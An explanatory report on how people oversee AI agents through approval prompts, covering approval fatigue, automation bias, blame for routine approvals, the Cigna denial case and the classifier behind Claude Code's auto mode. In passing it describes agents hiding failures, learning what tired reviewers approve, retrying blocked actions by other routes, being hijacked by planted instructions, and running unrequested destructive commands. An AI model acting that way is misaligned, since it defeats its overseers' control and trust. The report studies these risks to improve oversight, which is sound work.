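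The review covers research up to spring 2019. Later and separate work is consistent with its findings and doesn't change the range. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed staff on three heart wards at an English hospital, who overrode 69 percent of 199 alerts. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, a 2022 paper, cites a survey in which physicians on duty spent 49 minutes on about 56 alerts, less than a minute each.

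Automation bias can't explain most of these overrides, because the clinicians went against the software. Like users who approve an agent's commands, they chose the answer that let the work continue, and it was often the right one. If most alerts are irrelevant, a clinician who overrides them quickly has more time for patients but may miss the one that matters.

### Following the agent's lead

Automation bias is hard to isolate in approval data because an agent requests permission only for actions it already proposes, so every request is also a recommendation. A better test is to change the recommendation and see whether people's decisions change with it.

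Anthropic did this in another experiment, published in October 2026. The fullest press account is *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Fifty experienced analysts used Claude Code to assess an invented advisory programme for farmers. They had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers instructed each agent to favour one option, selected at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

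The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Those who had already stated a preference switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 percent when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 percent reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 percent explicitly credited the AI.

The researchers assigned the preferences at random, so the agent's influence almost certainly caused the difference. But as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, both options were defensible, and someone who follows a good argument hasn't necessarily given up independent judgment. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation. 54 percent of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured it, compared with 36 percent when it didn't.

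The experiment therefore measures how far an agent can steer experts, and doesn't show that they would accept an obvious error. TecnoAndroid describes a July 2026 study that comes closer to testing this, with 3,132 people in five experiments. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, they answered more often, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Money for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The participants were answering quiz-like questions, not supervising an agent, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a bank.

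At the bank, an agent's request might include the sentence "account change confirmed by supplier email". A reviewer who reads it before looking at the email may check that the email exists but forget to ask if it is genuine. If reviewers judge the invoice before they see the agent's view, the bank can at least measure how often they change their minds.

### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

In 1983, long before AI agents, Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argued that automation weakens the people who supervise it. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the irony, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

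At the invented bank, a clerk who has processed invoices for ten years can recognise a forged one partly from having seen so many genuine ones. Once the agent does this work, the clerk sees only a few unusual cases. After a few years, some reviewers will never have processed invoices themselves. They can follow a checklist, but will have more trouble spotting a fraud it doesn't describe.

This loss of skill is hard to observe in a short experiment. Nobody forgets how to read a command within one session, so this can't explain the decline among Anthropic's testers. A study would have to follow reviewers for months and regularly test how well they do the work unaided. It would also need a comparison group that kept doing the work, because frauds may become harder to detect over time.

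Much of the evidence about agents so far is self-reported. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 in-depth interviews. According to Inc. Russia, developers worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and check code. Their worry is a reason to measure whether they have become worse at checking, but it doesn't establish that they have. These employees also use AI more than most people do and may have learned other skills that help them supervise it.

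### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues combine these effects into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it.

One argument starts from the need for people to check an agent while it works, because nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. The reviewer has to follow a lot of fast-moving information, often while using the same agent to finish a task. As approvals accumulate, the reviewer pays less attention and relies on shortcuts. In the longer term, the reviewer also practises the underlying work less and loses the ability to recognise mistakes.

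Finally, routine approval can create a feedback loop. If a developer trains the agent using approval as a sign of success, the agent can learn from a tired reviewer's decisions what gets past tired reviewers. It might then produce confidently worded summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even weaker.

The evidence is uneven across these steps.

| Step | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from other technology |
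|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can't keep up with the information | Studies and reports of people using coding agents | Research on attention and mental overload |
| The reviewer pays less attention as approvals accumulate | Users' own reports and Anthropic's account of approval fatigue; the August experiment adds a measured decline | Research on how people supervise automated systems |
| The reviewer relies on shortcuts | Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests | People took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy |
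| The reviewer loses skill | Developers' reports of feeling distant from the code they have to review | Bainbridge's work, later studies of automation, and research on people who write essays with a chatbot |
| Poor approvals train the agent to obtain more of them | Experiments in which agents concealed their failures, though not in response to tired reviewers | Studies of chatbots that flatter users, who then prefer them |

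The early steps therefore have some direct support from studies of agents, while the claim about lost skill rests mostly on evidence from other kinds of automation. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a potential one. Confirming it would require showing that an agent's behaviour changed after training on careless approvals, and that reviewers then missed more problems.

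Reviewer fatigue and loss of skill have different causes. Repeated approval may tire a reviewer within hours, but a bank clerk loses skill by no longer doing the work, even if the bank never asks for approvals. Removing the approvals would therefore prevent the fatigue but could still leave the bank with staff who can't take over when the agent fails.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a longer plan. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupted more often may have learned where to look, but we lack evidence on whether they also caught more mistakes.

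They also reject the view that better agents will make human oversight unnecessary, partly because nobody has shown that agents can become reliable enough. Bainbridge's irony would still apply as agents improve, since a more reliable agent gives its reviewers less practice at finding mistakes. A better agent can still leave the bank better off. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 escalated payments are fraudulent and reviewers catch 60 percent of them, stopping 120 frauds and missing 80. If a better agent rejects most frauds itself, perhaps only 20 of the 100,000 payments reaching reviewers are fraudulent, and the catch rate falls to 15 percent because reviewers no longer expect fraud. They stop three and miss 17. The bank loses far less money to fraud, but it now pays for 100,000 reviews to stop three frauds.

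## Who answers for an action that was approved by routine

Suppose the invented bank's reviewer has 40 requests waiting ten minutes before the day's cut-off, which leaves 15 seconds for each. One reads "furniture supplier, €18,400, matches order". The reviewer approves it, and the money goes to the fraudster. Three weeks later, the real supplier asks why nobody has paid. The bank's log contains the reviewer's name, the time and the word "approved", so the payment is recorded as a person's decision.

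The bank still owes the supplier €18,400, because paying a fraudster normally doesn't settle a debt to someone else. The bank will want to know who was at fault, and if this has happened many times, a supervisor or a court may ask too.

### What each person knew and could change

The fraudster is most to blame, but the bank will probably never find them. Within the bank, the obvious candidate is the reviewer, who had the power to refuse but knew only what was on the screen. A three-minute call to the supplier would have taken the time for 12 other requests, and under default denial the suppliers in those requests would have gone unpaid that day. Still, the reviewer could have told someone that 15 seconds per request wasn't enough. A reviewer who silently approved payments this way for months seems partly responsible.

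The manager who set the workload knew how many requests arrived and how many people reviewed them, and could have worked out the 15 seconds by division. The manager could also have added a reviewer or moved the cut-off, but may not have known that the screen left out the changed account number.

The bank, as deployer, decided what the agent could do, which payments went to a reviewer and what the reviewer saw. Perhaps no single employee knew all of this. A product team designed the screen, compliance wrote the escalation rule, and the accounts department hired the reviewers. Each choice may have been reasonable by itself, and only senior managers could have changed all three.

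If the bank bought the agent, the provider may know from its own tests how often the agent accepts forged invoices. It could also improve the approval screen for every customer at once. But it probably doesn't know how many reviewers the bank employs. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen such information gaps between the company that develops the model, the one that builds the agent and the one that uses it. They call the result a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is fragmented among many contributors. They doubt that requiring providers to disclose more will solve it.

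One person's responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce another's. The manager can be fully at fault for an impossible workload while the reviewer is also at fault for hiding it. But investigators who start from the log will find the reviewer first.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person can be blamed for an accident despite having had little control over the automated system involved. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

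One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps because they believed too much water was flowing, when the reactor was actually losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

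Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the plane's nose when they needed to lower it. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, only the pilot can have failed if the handover goes badly.

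A contract for an AI agent could easily have the same effect. If it defines the agent as working correctly whenever the agent asks for approval, the reviewer is responsible for every mistake they approve.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was at fault, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but that doesn't explain why the braking was off.

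Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had established the manufacturer's fault, and because the technician had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. By this reasoning, approval logs make a moral crumple zone more likely, because they immediately link the action to a named person who appears to have had a chance to stop it.

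Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and how the American media covered them, so it doesn't show how often operators take undue blame. She also studies perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and the two can differ a good deal, as the Cigna case below shows.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a related argument about public policy. Green surveyed 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, or that human involvement be "meaningful".

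Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges overrule risk assessments, but typically in harmful ways. Explaining an algorithm's output can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more.

The second objection is that the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose them to the staff who operate them. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

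Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. Before using it, the agency would have to justify in writing that an algorithm is suitable at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. A private bank has no such public review, but it could require the same justification and evidence of itself. Before relying on reviewers, it would have to show that they catch a useful share of frauds at the planned workload.

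One reply from defenders of human review is that much of Green's evidence concerns people second-guessing predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which software often makes better than they do. A reviewer at the bank, by contrast, can phone the supplier and learn something the agent doesn't know. This reply works only if the reviewer has time to call.

Green also acknowledges some evidence for human review. One evaluation of a child welfare tool found that staff overrode many of its errors. People can also do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Green leaves open how far better design could improve oversight, and rejects simply removing people from these decisions.

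Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe what users need to oversee agents effectively: adequate knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. They agree that individual users can't achieve this alone, but conclude that builders and deployers should share the responsibility. On that view, the furniture payment shows that the bank gave its reviewer almost none of these conditions, not that human review fails.

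Another defence is the right to be heard by a person, which holds whether or not people make fewer mistakes than software. Green largely agrees, and would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion primarily or solely to people. But this defence applies only when a person actually makes the decision, not when an official signs whatever the software proposes.

The burden of proof is also hard to meet in practice. An agency can't fully measure how its staff oversee a system until they use it, so a strict rule might keep a worse existing process in place. A trial in which the software made proposals while staff continued to decide as before could avoid this problem. Green's objections concern human judgment on individual decisions, so they don't count against an emergency stop.

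### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum on how the US health insurer Cigna refused claims. Cigna's PxDx system checked each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system sent the claim to a Cigna doctor to sign a denial. PxDx was not an AI agent and relied mostly on a simple list, but the doctors' role was much like that of the bank's reviewer.

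According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said denying 50 claims at a time took ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records, and Cigna sent doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

One of the patients, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

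Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed payment for routine screenings and never prevented care, because patients had already received the service. That is true of the service already received, but a patient who expects a bill may skip the next test.

Patients sued in federal court in California in 2023. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides summarised the case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim before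 agreeing to a denial. This list doesn't mention the patient's medical records. A doctor may not need them to judge a mismatched code, but one who reads only codes adds little to the software's check.

On 31 March 2025, the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs from the case. The judge let the other three proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests, and let two of them also proceed with claims under California's unfair competition law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), the plaintiffs could have amended the dismissed claims but chose not to.

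The case has moved slowly since then, and the California court has not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

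The plaintiffs in the California suit sought money from two Cigna companies and did not sue the doctors who signed the denials. Doctors still took some of the public blame, because ProPublica named several and reported how many claims each had denied.

### What liability law adds

Outsiders can usually hold a firm liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the hypothetical bank can't escape a claim by blaming its reviewer. Whether it can recover money from the agent's provider depends mostly on their contract.

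The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives injured individuals another way to claim compensation. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

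The directive also prevents a provider from reducing its liability to an injured person because someone else's act or omission, such as a reviewer's, contributed to the damage. If a defective hospital agent proposes the wrong treatment and a hurried nurse approves it, the provider can't reduce the patient's compensation on the grounds that the nurse should have noticed the error. The patient may also have a claim against the hospital under national law.

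However, the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss, and excludes property and data used solely for professional purposes. So the bank couldn't use it to recover the €18,400, nor could a person whose loan an agent wrongly refused use it to claim compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

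Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, banks must assign responsibility for each important area to a named senior manager. Regulators can penalise that manager if they prove that the firm broke a rule in the area and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier adequately.

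If the invented bank's London branch relied on 15-second reviews, the manager responsible for payments would have to explain what they had done about it. Monthly reports showing the time per review would be strong evidence that the manager knew. The regime gives senior managers a personal reason to ask about workload, which partly remedies the moral crumple zone. But a single bad payment probably wouldn't mean that the bank had broken a rule. The regulators' conduct rules also require ordinary bank staff to act with due care, so the reviewer could also be held responsible.

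Professionals may face a stricter test. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that if a lawyer, physician or financial adviser consistently defers to an agent and an error follows, the question will be whether they exercised the independent judgment their role requires. A doctor who signs denials in batches could therefore have more to lose than a payments clerk.

### When only approvals attract blame

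After the furniture fraud, the bank might decide to discipline any reviewer who approves a fraudulent payment. If nobody checks refusals, reviewers are then safest refusing anything slightly unusual.

In the London branch example, a fraud costs £50,000 and wrongly refusing a sound payment costs £100. Once the reviewer has examined a payment, it makes sense to refuse it if the remaining chance of fraud is above about 1 in 500. If the reviewer expects a tenth of the blame that the cost of a wrongful refusal would justify, that threshold falls to about 1 in 5,000. If they expect no blame for wrongful refusals, any doubt is enough reason to refuse.

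Suppose this fear raises the reviewers' catch rate from 60 to 70 percent but also raises wrongful refusals from 2 to 20 percent. For every 500 payments, one of them fraudulent, the branch saves another £5,000 on average. It also refuses about 90 more sound payments, which costs £9,000.

Refusals also lengthen the queue. If the invented bank's five reviewers refuse a fifth of their 60 requests an hour and the accounts department resubmits each one once, the load rises to 72 an hour. The average wait at that load was 18 minutes. More payments miss the cut-off, so managers may tell reviewers to hurry, which brings back the 15-second reviews.

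The American judges in Green's survey may be an example of this. In several jurisdictions, they often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done. Green doesn't attribute the pattern to fear of blame, and that fear can't be the whole explanation, because judges were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score.

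Cigna's doctors faced the opposite pressure. If few patients appealed, the doctors seldom heard about a wrongful denial again, while each claim they examined closely slowed the count on their scorecard. Reviewers tend to make whichever mistake is less likely to have consequences for them. A firm that wants balanced decisions therefore has to look for wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals, and shouldn't punish reviewers for dangers the screen didn't show.

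### What an approval record has to contain

A log entry with only a name, a time and the word "approved" shows who clicked, but not whether they reviewed anything. To judge that, the bank needs a record of the conditions under which the reviewer decided. The details below are invented.

| What to record | Entry for the furniture payment | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen displayed | "Furniture supplier, €18,400, matches order", with no mention of the new account | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the fraud |
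| Time spent | 15 seconds, with 39 other requests waiting | Whether the reviewer could have checked anything |
| Reasons | None | What the reviewer checked and relied on |
| Power to refuse | Permission to refuse without a manager's consent; managers reversed six of the reviewer's last ten refusals | Whether refusal was a real option |

The bank should save a copy of what the reviewer saw on the display, because the underlying data may have contained facts that were not shown. In this case, the new account number was in the supplier register all along, so an investigator who looked only at the register might conclude that the reviewer had ignored it.

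Review time is better evidence that a request went unread than that someone read it. Nobody can read a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who spends four minutes on a payment may have been away from the desk. Batch approvals also need their own label, since an average time per file doesn't show whether a doctor opened one file for a minute and signed the next 49 unread. The same entry should include the number of waiting requests, so that the 15 seconds can also be traced to whoever set the workload, rather than only to a reviewer who looks careless.

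A useful reason describes a check that someone else could repeat, such as "phoned the number in the old contract; supplier denies changing banks". Choosing from a menu of standard reasons is quicker, but reviewers can pick one without doing anything, as clinicians can with "will monitor" on a drug alert. Some of the jurisdictions Green describes require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overriding an algorithm but nothing comparable for following it, which makes agreement easier. A bank should therefore ask for reasons for approvals too, at least sometimes.

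The power to refuse is hardest to document, because a reviewer may have permission to refuse but be afraid to use it. The bank can record how often managers reverse refusals and whether reviewers have speed targets. It could also add a "not enough time to decide" button that sends the request to someone else and counts as a warning to the manager. For loan refusals, these records would also help establish who really made the decision, which was the question in the SCHUFA case.

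Even a complete record is useful only if somebody reads it. The Mondaq commentary points out that agents can generate more log data than any team could review, so a firm may mistake storage for oversight. Keeping the record also takes time, and on a busy team an extra half-minute per review can make payments wait much longer. Software can save what the reviewer saw, the timing and the queue length without slowing reviewers. The bank could then ask for written reasons only for large payments and a random sample of the rest.

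## Reducing approvals and testing the reviewers who remain

The hypothetical bank can send fewer payments to reviewers, help them catch more of the fraudulent payments they review, or let software make some of the decisions. The most helpful option depends on why its reviewers miss harmful actions.

### Approving a plan or a budget

A reviewer could approve the agent's plan for the day instead of approving payments one by one. The plan might list 580 payments that match an order and go to accounts the bank has used before. The reviewer makes one decision about the list and looks separately at the 20 payments that don't fit. This mainly reduces approval fatigue, but it may also make some errors easier to see. For example, two €40,000 payments to the same supplier look odd next to each other in a list, but might not if they arrive an hour apart.

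One approval in the morning may be too few. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54 percent. Eighty-one percent of participants strongly preferred this approach, and people in a preliminary study had disliked checking only at the end. These results concern speed and preference, so they don't show that people stopped more harmful actions.

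An approved plan protects the bank only if the agent follows it. Before sending each payment, software should compare it with the approved list and return it to the reviewer if the amount or account differs.

A spending limit reduces approvals without anyone reading a plan. In Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*, Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services asks whether a customer support agent should be able to refund $100 or $200 by itself. The right limit depends on how much the firm can afford to lose before somebody notices.

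Suppose the invented bank lets its agent pay up to €5,000 a day in total to recently changed accounts. The €18,400 furniture payment would exceed this budget and go to a reviewer. Smaller frauds could get through, but they would cost at most €25,000 in a five-day week, and splitting an invoice wouldn't help the fraudster because the limit applies to the total. But payments to genuine suppliers may use up the budget by ten in the morning, after which every payment to a recently changed account needs a review.

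### Prohibitions and later checks

A fixed prohibition works even when staff are tired, trusting or unskilled, because nobody has to review the action. Getting people to commit to one is difficult. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

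The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants didn't reliably save time once the researchers counted the time spent writing the rules. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the assigned task and still went ahead, the rules had referred 133 to participants, who approved them, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A compliance department that has dealt with real frauds might be more willing to write "never" rules, but it too may prefer "ask" because that postpones an awkward decision.

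The bank could also release routine payments without approval and check a random sample afterwards. If it checks 30 of its 600 daily payments, a single fraud has a 5 percent chance of being in the sample. Sampling is much better at finding repeated mistakes. If the agent makes the same mistake in 12 payments a day, the sample has about a 46 percent chance of including at least one on the first day, and about 84 percent within three days. The bank has to accept the losses in the meantime, so this suits small or recoverable payments. Sampling also gives reviewers time to examine a few payments properly, and lets the bank estimate how much harm it is missing.

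### Protecting the reviewers' attention

Firms can address approval fatigue by capping each reviewer's workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. If requests exceed the cap, the firm has to slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, because otherwise the cap would only lengthen the queue.

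Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, which gives some reason to expect a cap on requests to help. The expected benefit is only modest, because they missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The right cap probably differs between simple duplicate invoices and disputed consultancy bills, and a bank would have to find it by testing its own staff.

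Rotation can address both fatigue and loss of skill, depending on what people rotate to. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving reviewers between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends keeping a share of decisions for people. If the invented bank kept 2 percent of its invoices for people to process from start to finish, each of its five reviewers would handle two or three a day, which may be too few to keep anyone in practice. Another drawback of rotation is that reviewers who move on take with them what they have learned about particular suppliers.

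Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, to reduce automation bias. This fits Green's evidence on preliminary decisions. At the bank, the screen would show the invoice, the order and the supplier's old and new accounts, and the reviewer would choose "pay" or "refuse" before reading the agent's reasons.

An agent's request for approval already reveals that it plans to act. The bank could hide this by mixing in some invoices that the agent had rejected. Reviewers would then have to judge each invoice on its merits, and might also find a few from genuine suppliers that the agent had wrongly rejected. This kind of review takes longer per case, and Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. It therefore seems better to reserve such reviews for large or unusual payments.

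### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has gone further with Claude Code's auto mode, in which the automated classifier from the experiment with 1,053 testers replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page describes how the software treats different actions.

| Action | What normally happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Editing an ordinary file in the project folder | It runs without going to the classifier |
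| Installing a package that the project already lists | The classifier allows it |
| Deploying to production, or overwriting a project's shared history | The classifier blocks it unless the user has named that specific action |
| Sending secrets or private code to an outside destination | Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally |
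| Any action that matches a user's "deny" rule | The software blocks it in every mode |

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved. Leaving out files and web pages also prevents instructions hidden in them from reaching the classifier directly. But this means the classifier sometimes can't identify where a detail came from. If a payments agent used a similar check, the classifier would receive the new account number but not the fraudulent email that supplied it.

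The version Anthropic described in March has two stages. A quick filter, which errs towards blocking, checks every action that reaches the classifier. If the filter flags one, the model reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision.

In Anthropic's tests, the quick filter alone flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. The longer look reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the share missed to 17 percent. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions. A bank could instead send a person the actions on which the two stages disagree. At the rates in Anthropic's tests, that would be about 8 percent of ordinary actions, or about 49 of the invented bank's 600 payments a day, though the rates for payments would probably be different.

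In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. The same error could occur at the bank if a classifier treated "pay everything overdue" as permission to pay a new account.

A command can also do more than the user expects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had requested exactly those commands. One also overwrote source code, and the other deleted three database tables. The paper's method runs a command in an isolated environment and gives the approver a short report of what changed. In both cases, the report contained enough evidence to block the command. The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the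 report. A bank can't try out a real payment, but it can simulate the resulting entries in its accounts and show the reviewer which account would receive the money.

Auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and users can't change these limits. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. If no user is there to answer, the action doesn't run, but the agent continues with other work.

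The limit of three matters because an agent may keep looking for another way to do what the classifier has blocked. If each attempt had an independent 11 percent chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through about 30 percent of the time. Real attempts are probably similar to each other, so the true figure may be lower. After the third block, the user has to judge a difficult case and may not have followed the work for an hour. A careless approval then lets the action through and restarts auto mode.

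Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, defaults to manual mode. These exceptions matter to a hospital or bank that wants to copy auto mode, because they apply to settings much like its own.

### What the session comparison can show

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, which seems to favour the classifier. The sessions came from accounts whose holders had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, such as for deleting rows from a production database. The gap remained at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

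The comparison wasn't randomised, and someone working on a live database might have chosen manual approval because a mistake would be serious. Manual sessions could then contain more serious harm even if the prompts prevented some of it. Grading is also difficult, because a user who approved a deletion may have wanted it without having asked for it.

Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it also depends on how often the safety systems flag each kind. Suppose, with invented rates, that they flag 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, that would be 100 manual sessions and 300 in auto mode. At Anthropic's rates for flagged sessions, about six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall, despite its lower rate among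 flagged sessions. The real flagging rates may be equal, in which case this problem disappears.

A better study would randomly assign willing users to one of the modes and count harm in a random sample of all their sessions. This seems feasible, since people already use both modes.

Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the system. The safety company Apollo Research wrote synthetic attacks, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions in the material they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09 percent of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so the result is good evidence about the models but little evidence of how much the classifier added.

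### Remove the reviewer or redesign the review?

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that having people approve an agent's actions one after another soon stops working. He predicts in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that reviewers will do a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but gradually stop after weeks of false alarms. He calls this normalisation of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal.

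Amazon's alternative is to hold a person responsible for an agent throughout its work, even if that person doesn't approve each step. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs show that it acted for a particular employee. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software narrows those permissions for each task. Brandwine also recommends telling an agent why it can't do something, because an agent told only that it lacks permission tends to look for another way to do it.

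This approach gives employees a reason to deploy agents carefully, but holding an employee responsible for a payment doesn't stop it. If no fixed rule catches the furniture fraud, the responsible employee will learn about it from the supplier three weeks later.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that people lose attention, but want developers and employers to redesign the work around the reviewer. Besides rotation and recording a view first, they propose grouping related actions for review and automating anything that needs no judgment. At important moments, an on-screen prompt could have the reviewer identify the assumption an approval depends on. Employers would schedule breaks, retrain reviewers and drop targets that reward speed. The reviewer also shouldn't be someone who benefits from the approval, such as an accounts clerk who wants the invoices paid by five o'clock.

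They don't expect any single measure to be enough. Breaks, rotation and audits still work after a reviewer's judgment has declined, because they don't depend on the reviewer noticing the decline. The proposals draw on research into automation and decision-making, but the paper doesn't test them all together on people who supervise agents. Hossain and colleagues' experiment with fuller approval prompts gives some direct support for better screens, but it lasted only about 20 minutes per person.

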